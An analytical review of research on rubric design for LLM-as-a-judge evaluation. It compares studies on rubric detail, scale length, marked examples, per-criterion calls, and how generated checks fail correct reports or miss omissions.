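The cleanest test is to have one model score the same work with and without a rubric, then compare both sets of scores with human scores. Some of the most quotable results come from other comparisons, such as one between a strong judge and a weak judge using the same rubric.

### What a judge already knows

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, came close to the ideal test. They took eight collections of text, including news summaries, conversations, stories and step-by-step reasoning, that people had already rated on a total of 34 criteria. They gave each judge three prompts. The first asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The second added the criterion's name, such as "logicality". The third, a full rubric, also defined the criterion and described each score.

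The table shows the Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings. It is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Judge | General prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
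| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Every judge agreed better with human judgement when given the full rubric than when given the general prompt. But almost all of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the criterion's name. Adding the definitions and level descriptions improved agreement by more than 0.05 for the two smallest models and reduced it for Phi-3. The average gain from adding them was less than 0.02 across the six judges.

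Even the benefit of naming the criterion is partly an artefact. The people had rated one particular quality, such as how surprising a story was, while a judge with the general prompt had to rate overall quality. Naming the criterion may therefore have improved agreement simply because the judge was then rating the same thing as the people.

Some of the level descriptions also contained very little information. For logicality, a story deserved a 3 if it "roughly makes sense", which a model that knows what "logical" means could have guessed.

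The full rubric helped more where the criteria were unusual or the task was hard. Averaged over the judges, it raised the correlation from 0.193 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.294 to 0.392 on reasoning problems, but only from 0.421 to 0.426 on conversations. The results for single criteria were erratic. For harmlessness, the correlation was 0.486 with the general prompt, 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.928 with the full rubric. For insightfulness, naming the criterion raised the correlation from 0.327 to 0.444, but the full rubric lowered it to 0.339.

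Scores for plain text quality sometimes agreed best with human ratings when the model had no prompt. Murugadoss and colleagues also calculated each text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the words. On criteria such as fluency and readability, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. People apparently gave higher ratings to text that was easier for a model to predict, so a judge could match their ratings fairly well on these criteria without instructions.

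All of these judges are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Current models have probably learned even more about what people mean by coherence or fluency, so I wouldn't assume that a generic description helps them more than it helped GPT-4 Turbo.

### Criteria written for one question

A general criterion such as completeness leaves the judge to work out what a complete answer would contain, whereas a case-specific rubric spells it out. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared the two on HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote separate checks. The judges were Qwen models of several sizes, and each had four set-ups:

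- no rubric, with a single overall score;
- five broad criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following;
- 37 narrower criteria that many conversations share;
- the criteria that physicians had written for that particular conversation.

The judge with a rubric considered one criterion at a time, and software added up the points. The test was whether a physician's answer scored higher than a deliberately bad one.

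Across the Qwen models, criteria specific to each conversation consistently gave the highest accuracy. The 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric, but Dhole and Agichtein don't claim this advantage for the five broad criteria. Judges often rated both the good and bad answers as meeting the coarser criteria, which produced many ties.

One of the conversations suggests why. A woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. A polite, accurate answer about childbirth in general could pass if the judge scored only communication and accuracy. The physicians' criteria give the judge much more specific things to check. An answer gains 10 points for advising her to work with the staff to arrange immediate transport, and loses 10 for recommending manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on herself.

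But the test favoured case-specific criteria. Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad answers by giving a model the medical question together with criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer is likely to miss what the right criteria cover. A test using two plausible answers that physicians had ranked would be harder and closer to what most developers need.

The rubric-free judge also gave only one score, while the others combined several verdicts, which gave them more chances to break a tie. Preferring the physicians' answers is only a rough stand-in for agreeing with human scores, because a physician's answer isn't necessarily a good one. When a small Qwen model graded these answers against the physicians' own criteria, they earned on average only about 37 percent of the available points.

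### Two tutors and 96 essays

Bai and colleagues tested agreement more directly when they validated iRULER's scores. They had two English tutors, with five and eight years' experience, mark 96 essays from their writing experiment. Both tutors marked 24 of the essays, and they split the other 72. The researchers compared the tutors' marks with those of the rubric-based judge and the text-based judge, which gave only an overall score.

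| Score | Agreement between tutors (alpha) | Rubric-based judge and tutors (weighted kappa) | 95% confidence interval for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.35–0.69 |
| Organisation | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.44–0.70 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.51–0.79 |
| Language use | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.61–0.83 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81–0.92 |

The text-based judge's total had a weighted kappa of 0.76, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.81. The intervals for the two judges' totals meet at 0.81, but this is weak evidence that the difference is due to chance, because the gap of 0.12 would be about two and a half times its standard error if the estimates were independent. A direct test of the difference would probably be more precise, since both judges marked the same essays, but the paper doesn't report one. The true uncertainty may be larger than the intervals suggest, because the 96 essays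 were revisions of only four originals and so carry less information than 96 unrelated essays would.

A bigger problem is that the tutors used the same rubric as the rubric-based judge. The result shows that a model and two tutors can apply one rubric in much the same way, which is what a teacher with a fixed marking scheme wants, but not that the rubric brought the model closer to what the tutors would have thought of the essays without it. Some tutors would have to mark without the rubric to test this.

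The shared rubric also gave the tutors and the rubric-based judge a common scale. The text-based judge had no definition of what 60 out of 100 meant, so its lower kappa may partly reflect a difference in strictness, which would not affect a rank correlation.

Agreement on the separate criteria was much lower than on the total, partly because errors can cancel out. Suppose the tutors give an essay level 4 for content and level 3 for organisation, and the judge gives it 3 and 4. If the criteria have equal weights, the totals match even though both of the judge's scores are wrong. This may not matter to a teacher who only needs a mark, but a student who reads the comments would work on the content when the tutors thought the organisation was weaker.

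Bai and colleagues also compared the model's scores with existing expert scores for 640 other essays. Agreement was again weakest for content, with a weighted kappa of 0.52, and strongest for language use, at 0.66.

### RAND's baseline

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) does not show whether rubrics improve agreement with human judgement, because every judge in the study had one. It found that a judge with the whole rubric in one prompt had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline, but the baseline judges were weaker models with the same rubric.

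The measure was normalised mean absolute error, the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' as a share of the scale. The reduction of 9 percentage points comes from TwistDNA, in which experts gave scores from 0 to 6 to AI agents' attempts to order DNA. GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 0.129, or about 0.8 points on that scale, and the full GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038, or about 0.2 points. That reduction was the best result on TwistDNA. GPT-4o mini improved on the baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

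The reductions of 21 to 25 points come from HarmBench, in which people judged whether models had complied with harmful requests. The baseline was the original Prometheus, the open judge from 2023, which had an error of 0.346. Dev and colleagues attribute its poor performance mainly to its older, weaker underlying model, so these figures measure the benefit of a better judge.

The study is more informative about how to give a judge its rubric. Besides the single prompt, the researchers tried four methods:

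- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail;
- asking about one item at a time and adding up the yes/no answers;
- splitting the rubric into weighted subcriteria;
- having software search for a better prompt.

They used five judges and four sets of expert-scored work: the two above, plus 235 school essays and 48 answers to specialised biology questions. The table compares errors for the same judge, so lower numbers are better.

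| Judge | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, subcriteria | HarmBench, whole rubric | HarmBench, subcriteria | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
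| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Splitting the rubric into subcriteria increased the error in all ten comparisons, though by almost nothing for GPT-4.1 on essays. Asking about one biology item at a time seemed to reduce the error for the three smaller judges and increase it for the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. However, with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On TwistDNA, the same method increased the error for all five judges.

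These results don't establish that analytic rubrics are less accurate than holistic ones. A model created the subcriteria, and software chose their weights to minimise the error on 85 pieces of synthetic work, which one model wrote and another scored. The researchers suspect that the weights fitted this work too closely. Subcriteria from an experienced teacher, with weights fitted to real marks, might do much better.

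The other automated methods sometimes failed badly. A rewritten rubric made little difference to GPT-4.1's error on essays but raised it from 0.098 to 0.436 on HarmBench. With the optimised prompt for TwistDNA, four of the five judges had the same error, 0.188, which suggests they gave nearly every attempt the same score.

Dev and colleagues also gave the original rubrics to six people without expertise in the subject. On essays, three administrative assistants had an average error of 0.159, compared with GPT-4.1's 0.134. On biology, three research assistants had an average error of 0.187, compared with 0.120. In the researchers' most cautious analysis, the model's advantage was 3 points on essays and a non-significant 1.5 points on biology. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a good LLM judge with an expert's rubric may be at least as accurate as a non-expert with the same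 one.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. This is sensible advice for someone who already has a rubric, because the single prompt is also the cheapest method, but the advice doesn't help determine whether the rubric was worth writing.

The results from 2026 are therefore consistent with the finding that detailed instructions often add little. Murugadoss and colleagues tested criteria that apply to almost any text of a given kind, and the five broad medical criteria did no better than their result would predict. The more promising medical results came from criteria that included facts about the individual case. A rubric probably improves accuracy most when it contains something the judge would not otherwise take into account, such as the missing surgery unit or a teacher's rule about sources.

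### Too lenient or too strict?

An agreement figure doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. A judge can pass items that experts would fail, fail items that experts would pass, or do both on the same piece of work.

Older judges were often lenient. When Murugadoss and colleagues had models rate the logical correctness of answers, only GPT-4 gave low scores to answers with faulty logic. The others gave mostly high scores. GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings was 0.68, twice that of Llama 3 70B.

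Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, also found that model graders were too lenient, and then built one that was stricter than their experts. The grader marked research plans against ten requirements for each research goal. Models small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware often passed too much, so the team had the grader list a plan's weaknesses before marking it. A plan met a requirement only if the relevant part violated none of seven guidelines, which included giving specific details, justifying the approach and overlooking no flaws.

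The human experts were more lenient, generally passing an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They passed 73.8 percent of the items for plans from the original model and 79.8 percent for plans from the trained one. Claude Sonnet 4, using the strict rule, passed only 24.1 percent of items for reference solutions that another model had summarised from published papers. This gap doesn't measure the judge's strictness, because the texts were different and Goel and colleagues describe the summaries as vague. But the two rules will conflict whenever a plan addresses a requirement imperfectly.

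Suppose a research plan fully meets five of ten requirements, partly meets three and misses two. A judge that passes partly met items gives it 0.8, and a judge that fails them gives it 0.5, though neither has misread the plan. The rubric's author can prevent this disagreement by saying what counts as met or by adding a middle level. With half credit for partly met items, the plan would score 0.65. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of the values that AI agents display, uses a middle level. It scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and describes the behaviour that earns each score.

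Models and human experts can still disagree when they use the same guidelines. In Goel and colleagues' study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 used the experts' guidelines, but the models' majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.297. That is better than chance, but kappa doesn't measure whether the models were too harsh or too generous.

A developer can check how well the judge agrees with experts by having them mark a sample of the work and counting, for each criterion, how often the judge passed work they failed, or the reverse. If the judge is too generous on one criterion and too harsh on another, the average score may look right, and making the whole prompt stricter would correct the generosity but worsen the harshness.

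## How detailed should the criteria and levels be?

Anyone writing a rubric has to decide how many criteria to include, how many levels to give each one, how fully to describe each level and whether to add examples. Whoever runs the judge also has to decide whether to ask about the criteria together or separately. A more detailed rubric takes more work to write and makes every judgement more expensive, and the added detail can change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate.

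### Longer level descriptions

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 exam essays by English learners, which experts had rated low, medium or high. One prompt contained the exam's full 375-word rubric, another contained a 78-word version, and a third contained only an instruction to give a score from 0 to 5.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed slightly better with the experts with the full rubric than with the short one, but the gain in weighted kappa was less than 0.01. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three did better with either rubric than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher scores. The full rubric roughly doubled the length of the prompt, while the short one added about a quarter.

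The test may have missed some of the benefit of detail. The experts' ratings were available only on three levels, so Yoshida converted the models' scores to match, which removed the difference between a 4 and a 5. Long descriptions could be most useful for making such distinctions.

Newer models have superseded all four of these. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though not on essays. Their prompts ranged from a minimal instruction to one that described the points on the scale and added principles, a procedure and examples. When the models rated how positive or negative sentences were, their agreement with people was almost identical with every prompt (an alpha of 0.963 or 0.964). For toxicity, the longest prompt raised alpha from 0.910 to 0.941, largely by correcting errors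 on a scale from −3 to 3, where the models may have treated zero as "neutral".

The models also checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions, given the correct answers. The prompt's level of detail barely affected their average accuracy, which was 96.5 percent, but it did affect which mistakes they made. Wrong answers that the judge passed made up 81.3 percent of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 percent with the longest. At those rates, a judge that makes 21 errors would pass about 17 wrong answers and fail 4 right ones with the shortest prompt, and pass about 11 wrong answers and fail 10 right ones with the longest.

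The accuracy figure is probably too high, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90 percent of their 60 set-ups agreed on it. The change in strictness is harder to dismiss, since it went in the same direction for nine of the ten models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal detail. That makes sense for sentiment, which any current model understands, but their tasks provide little evidence about rubrics that contain a teacher's own rules.

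### Marked examples and context

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of giving two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, more than the criteria. They used three sets of school essays and 250 responses to instructions. People had scored all of these both overall and on separate criteria. For the responses to instructions, the criteria were yes/no questions, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description.

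The researchers tried holistic rubrics and three versions of analytic rubrics: one with all criteria in one call, one with a separate call per criterion, and an edited version that also used separate calls but added context and three marked examples (strong, average and weak). The table shows Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs that the judge and the people ordered the same way minus the share they ordered in opposite ways. The criterion figures for essays are averages over four or five criteria.

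| Work | Judge | Overall score | Criteria in one call | One call per criterion | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Persuasive essays | Llama | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Essays about a story | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| Essays about a story | Llama | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Essays about an excerpt | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
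| Essays about an excerpt | Llama | 0.666 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions | Llama | 0.470 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Adding examples and context to plain separate calls significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria. Llama's agreement improved significantly on only two criteria and got significantly worse on three. On persuasive essays, the additions brought GPT-4o up to about the level that Llama had reached without them.

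The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the context. For persuasive essays, the context included a rule that markers should score the work a student had completed, even if it seemed unfinished. A model is unlikely to apply such a rule without being given it, and GPT-4o's gain was largest on these essays. But Llama was given the same rule and didn't improve.

Neither judge gained much from examples when checking whether responses followed instructions. Each instruction had its own questions, so the examples covered different questions from those the judge had to answer. By contrast, an example essay showed how to apply the same criterion to the same assignment.

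More examples aren't always better either. The holistic essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 marked essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on persuasive essays and from 0.695 to 0.687 on essays about the story, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on essays about the excerpt. Llama's agreement changed significantly only on the excerpt essays, where it also rose. The examples for the excerpt essays didn't include explanations of their scores, while those for the other two sets did, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of examples.

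Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics reduce agreement. The holistic rubric for persuasive essays combined many qualities in each level, and GPT-4o agreed better with people on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score. With the two simpler holistic rubrics, agreement was usually higher on the overall score than on the criteria. This is weak evidence because the sets also differed in their essays and human markers. Llama doesn't fit the pattern, since in the one-call version it agreed better with people on the overall score for persuasive essays than on any of the five criteria.

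A fairer comparison is how well each method predicts people's overall scores. On persuasive essays, GPT-4o's criterion scores reached a tau of 0.401 at best, compared with 0.437 when it gave an overall score directly. On instructions, the figures were 0.474 and 0.536. The aggregation rules may explain the gap, because Pareto dominance leaves many pairs of essays unranked and a pass rate gives trivial and essential instructions equal weight.

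A more detailed rubric cannot make a judge agree with experts who disagree with each other. GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 when all three experts gave a response the same overall score, 0.559 when two of them agreed, and 0.220 when none did. Some of this difference may arise because experts agree more often on responses that are easy to judge.

A criterion can also include examples. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, present 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people, for testing AI systems that search the web and write reports. Some criteria give a few short examples in brackets of what would count, such as a suitable study or policy. Nine experts marked 303 reports, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a language model judge's using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Adding the examples raised macro F1 by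 1 to 3 points out of 100 for pass/fail verdicts and by 2.5 to 3.6 points for three-level verdicts.

When a language model expanded the same criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, the judge agreed with the experts much less. For pass/fail verdicts on reports from Google's Gemini system, macro F1 fell from 0.760 to 0.564, with similar drops for the other systems' reports. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge was applying a different rubric from the experts, and the lower agreement may not mean that it applied its rubric badly.

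In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch tested two features, marked examples and shuffling the order of the answer options. The judges rated 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria. The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the reference label, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the researchers removed a feature.

| Set-up | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
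|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples and shuffling | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| With no safeguards | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than either feature. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so many of the small differences could be noise. For instance, removing every safeguard seems to have hurt GPT-5.4-nano less than removing shuffling alone. A language model created both the conversations and their reference labels, so these figures measure agreement with another model's labels more than with human judgement.

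### Two levels, three or a hundred?

ResearchRubrics seems to offer strong evidence for yes/no criteria. Experts and judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Macro F1 averaged 0.55, but rose to 0.73 when Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell good reports from bad ones.

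But the scores rose because merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them, not because the judges got better at judging. If an expert marks a criterion as partially satisfied and the judge marks it as not satisfied, they disagree on a three-level scale but agree on a two-level one. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer levels. If the verdicts were equally common, it would get a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two, which is nearly as large a gap as the one in the study.

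Partial credit did not change the ranking of the three research systems, which scored 0.677, 0.664 and 0.566 with it and 0.615, 0.597 and 0.487 without it. Someone who only needs to know which system is best could therefore leave it out here.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that assess how AI agents use software tools, recommends keeping three levels. When its researchers reduced the scale to two, the ranking of the judges changed almost completely. But they counted every middle verdict as correct, which favored the judges that gave the most middle verdicts. GPT-5.4 gave one 28.2 percent of the time and gained 11.9 points. The result shows that the rule for merging levels matters, but it isn't good evidence that three levels are more accurate than two.

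Results on longer scales conflict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that across all tasks combined, models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5, though they warn that combined results can hide differences between tasks. *PersistBench* (2026) tried scales of 5 to 10 points and also found 5 best, but it measured how well three judges agreed with one another, on only 30 samples. Two judges with slightly different opinions are more likely to choose the same level when each level covers a wider range.

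Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the opposite. The finer scales, 0 to 1 (with decimals) and 0 to 100, had an average error of 0.44 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. But one of the coarser scales was the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, and the human scores were averages of 10 or 15 ratings, so they could be numbers like 4.4. A perfect judge limited to whole numbers would still be off by about 0.25 points on average, which could account for the whole difference.

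None of these studies identifies a number of levels that is best for every task. For a judge that has to write a critique, a practical limit is the number of levels the rubric's author can describe distinctly. A 0–100 scale would need 101 descriptions, more than anyone could usefully write, so a writer who scores 63 can't look up what 64 would require.

### One vague criterion, rewritten twice

The following example is constructed. Suppose a teacher wants to judge the reasoning in the paragraph about opening the library on Sundays, and begins with this criterion:

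> Reasoning: the argument is convincing (1 to 4).

The teacher could describe each level:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The paragraph gives no reason for opening on Sundays |
| 2 | It gives a reason but doesn't explain why the reason supports Sunday opening |
| 3 | It explains how at least one reason supports Sunday opening, but ignores the cost or only repeats that the library matters |
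| 4 | It explains how each reason supports Sunday opening and gives a separate reason why the cost is worth paying |

Or the teacher could write checks:

- Does the paragraph give a reason for opening on Sundays?
- Does it explain how that reason supports Sunday opening?
- Does it mention the cost?
- Does it justify the cost without just repeating that libraries are important?

The paragraph is at level 2 because it says many people work all week but doesn't say that Sunday is when they could visit. It passes the first and third checks and fails the other two. Both versions catch the circular last sentence that the earlier rubric missed. The checks are easier to act on here because they identify two separate faults. The level 2 description mentions only one, so a writer would also have to read levels 3 and 4 to find the other.

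The levels also depend on writers improving in a fixed order. A paragraph that justified the cost well but never explained why Sunday was the right day would meet part of level 4 without reaching level 3. Two judges could reasonably place it at different levels, a problem that checks avoid.

Checks don't measure quality beyond the pass mark. "The cost would be small" and "two extra staff hours would cost less than the library spends on unread magazines" could both pass the last check, although the second is a much better argument. Once every check passes, a writer has nothing left to aim for. Checks can also hide progress below the pass mark, since a writer who turns a missing explanation into a half-finished one may fail both times. Splitting a check into smaller ones shows more of this progress but makes the list longer.

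Agreement figures alone aren't enough to choose between yes/no criteria and ordered levels. On Autorubric's chatbot conversations, Gemini matched the reference label 87 percent of the time for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, far more often than for any criterion with ordered levels. But kappa was lower for factual accuracy (0.64) than for naturalness (0.72), which had ordered levels and was scored with a weighted kappa that gives credit for near misses. Rao and Callison-Burch advise using yes/no criteria where the rubric's author can defend a clear threshold, and ordered levels where differences in degree are meaningful.

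A system can also combine partial verdicts with pass/fail scoring. The judge can record "partially satisfied" so that the writer sees what is partly done, and the software can count that verdict as a failure when it calculates the score.

### How many criteria, and how many calls?

Separate calls helped Llama more consistently than GPT-4o in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues. They significantly improved Llama's agreement with people on 11 of the 13 essay criteria and reduced it on none. GPT-4o's agreement improved on six criteria and fell on four. Three of those four were first or second in the list, so GPT-4o may have handled the early criteria well when one call covered them all, and had more trouble with later ones.

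Both judges did much better on yes/no questions about instructions when they answered each question in a separate call. Tau was about 0.45 with separate calls and about 0.17 when the judge answered all the questions together. When answering them together, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes" on every question.

This problem may have faded with newer models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges made 5,003 criterion-level decisions about 1,021 pieces of work from nine human-marked collections. On yes/no checks of chemistry answers and medical conversations, each of the three judges was about as accurate with one method as with the other.

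Accuracy was equivalent to within 5 percentage points in 16 of the 27 combinations of judge and collection, and the results were inconclusive in 7. Accuracy differed significantly in the other four. A single call raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on essays by English learners by about 6 points, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. Only the two gains remained significant in the main analysis after correction for the number of comparisons.

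Even those gains may come more from stricter scoring than from better reading. On average, Luna scored the learners' essays 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 levels too low with one call. It matched the human level 14 percent of the time with separate calls and 20 percent with one.

Methods with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Switching methods changed 24 percent of Luna's verdicts, while repeating the same one-call requests on a sample changed about 14 percent. A writer could therefore get different advice depending on the method, and a developer who looks only at average scores might not notice.

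Scoring each criterion in a separate call required 4.9 times as many requests as scoring them all in one call, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the judge. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge generates, including its reasoning, and it has to reason about every criterion either way.

These results are mostly compatible with RAND's finding against splitting criteria. Asking about each criterion in a separate call leaves the rubric author's criteria unchanged, whereas RAND's judges scored subcriteria that a model had created. RAND also measured errors in the total score, and Huynh and colleagues likewise found that combined criterion scores often predicted people's overall scores less well than a single overall judgement did. Dev and colleagues do suggest trying one item at a time with smaller models or long lists, which fits Llama's more consistent gains.

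The tests don't show how many criteria a current judge can handle in one call. The longest rubrics in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison had about ten criteria and were for whole conversations with a chatbot. None of the three judges did significantly worse on these with a single call, but there were only 25 such conversations, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate loss. ResearchRubrics has 20 to 43 criteria per question. A developer who wants to put that many into one prompt should first compare both methods on a sample that experts have marked.

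## How can sensible criteria add up to a wrong verdict?

A rubric can look reasonable line by line and still fail good work or pass bad work. It may require things that the task doesn't, or omit criteria that matter. The aggregation rule can also fail a whole report because of one small doubt. To study these faults, a researcher needs work whose correct verdict is already known.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented 12 company cloud systems, each with a short inventory of its settings and two security weaknesses they had planted. In one system, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off on the same storage account, so nobody would know who had read them. The inventory also lists minor points that a report may leave out, such as the lack of resource locks, which guard against accidental deletion.

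For each system, the researchers prepared two correct reports and four flawed ones. One flawed report missed a weakness, one invented a weakness, one attributed a real weakness to the wrong account, and one exaggerated the consequences. In total, there were 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones.

They then compared two rubrics, one written by hand with six checks per system and one written by Claude Opus 5.5 with 12. A report passed only if the judge answered "yes" to every check. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

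| How the judge applied the checks | Hand-written checks | Generated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, read as a whole | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

The judges caught every flawed report with both rubrics in all three formats. Changing the judge made little difference. With the yes/no checklists, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus passed 95.8 to 100 percent of correct reports under the hand-written checks but 0 to 4.2 percent under the generated ones.

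### Checks that ask for too much

The generated checks failed correct reports because they required content that the task hadn't asked for. In the payroll example, a correct report named the open folder and the missing logs, and noted that another public folder was harmless. A second generated rubric failed it on three checks because it didn't say that logging was also off on another account, mention resource locks, or recommend closing the folder to the public.

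A security manager might welcome all three additions, which is why people who read through a rubric leave such checks in. But a report shouldn't have to include the additions to pass. Requiring them also makes the critique worse, because a judge that follows this rubric will tell the writer of a correct report to add a paragraph about resource locks.

The experiment shows how much the verdict depends on what the checks require. It isn't evidence that people write better rubrics than models, because the researchers wrote their checks knowing which two weaknesses they had planted, while Opus saw only the inventories. The prompt also asked Opus for a rubric to decide whether a report was correct, without saying what a correct report had to contain. A careful person with the same instructions might well have required a recommended fix too.

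Adding checks to a rubric doesn't necessarily make it fail more correct reports. When the researchers went from two hand-written checks per system to four and then six, the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52.1 to 74.0 to 100 percent, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8 percent. With the generated rubric, the four checks that Opus ranked most important were alone enough to fail about four in five correct reports.

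Asgari and colleagues conclude that the judge "largely executes" the standard in the rubric. But their judges all come from one company, and earlier comparisons of Claude and Gemini found clear differences in strictness under the same checklists. Judges are also sometimes stricter or more lenient than the rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. In another case, the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user's request was in English.

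Rubrics written by experts can also be too demanding. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models look for faults in 1,135 criteria that physicians had written for 525 medical conversations. A majority of the models judged 55.9 percent of the criteria to be either aimed at the wrong thing or stricter than the user's request justified. The exact figure is unreliable because the models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty (an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault) and no person checked their labels. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), rigid but unnecessary rules made up 8.4 percent of human-written criteria and 13.7 percent of generated ones.

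A developer can find the worst of these checks without labelled outputs. If nearly every output, good or bad, fails a check, the check probably requires something the task doesn't.

### What the judge was never told to look for

Without a rubric, the same judges made the opposite mistake and passed incomplete reports. Given a free-form prompt to decide only whether each report was a correct findings report for the system, all three judges passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report that missed one of the two weaknesses, Haiku passed 83.3 percent of them, and Opus passed 75.0 percent. The incomplete reports contained only true statements, and the prompt didn't include an instruction to check for completeness.

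Including completeness in the criteria didn't fix this. On a generic scale from 1 to 5 that covered groundedness, completeness and actionability, Sonnet passed 95.8 percent of the reports that missed a weakness when the pass mark was 3, and 58.3 percent when it was 4. With a pass mark of 5, it passed none of them but also failed almost half of the correct reports.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same difficulty in medicine. They made flawed copies of notes from doctors' consultations, some with a fact removed and others with a false or altered statement. Counting ties as half, eight versions of a judge scored the flawed copy below the original in 79 to 94 percent of cases when the copy contained something false, but in 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent.

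Telling the judge to check for completeness mainly made it flag more notes, whether or not they omitted anything. A yes/no judge that checked only for unsupported statements flagged 9.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 8.9 percent of the complete ones. With completeness added to its instructions, it flagged 40.3 and 31.8 percent, respectively.

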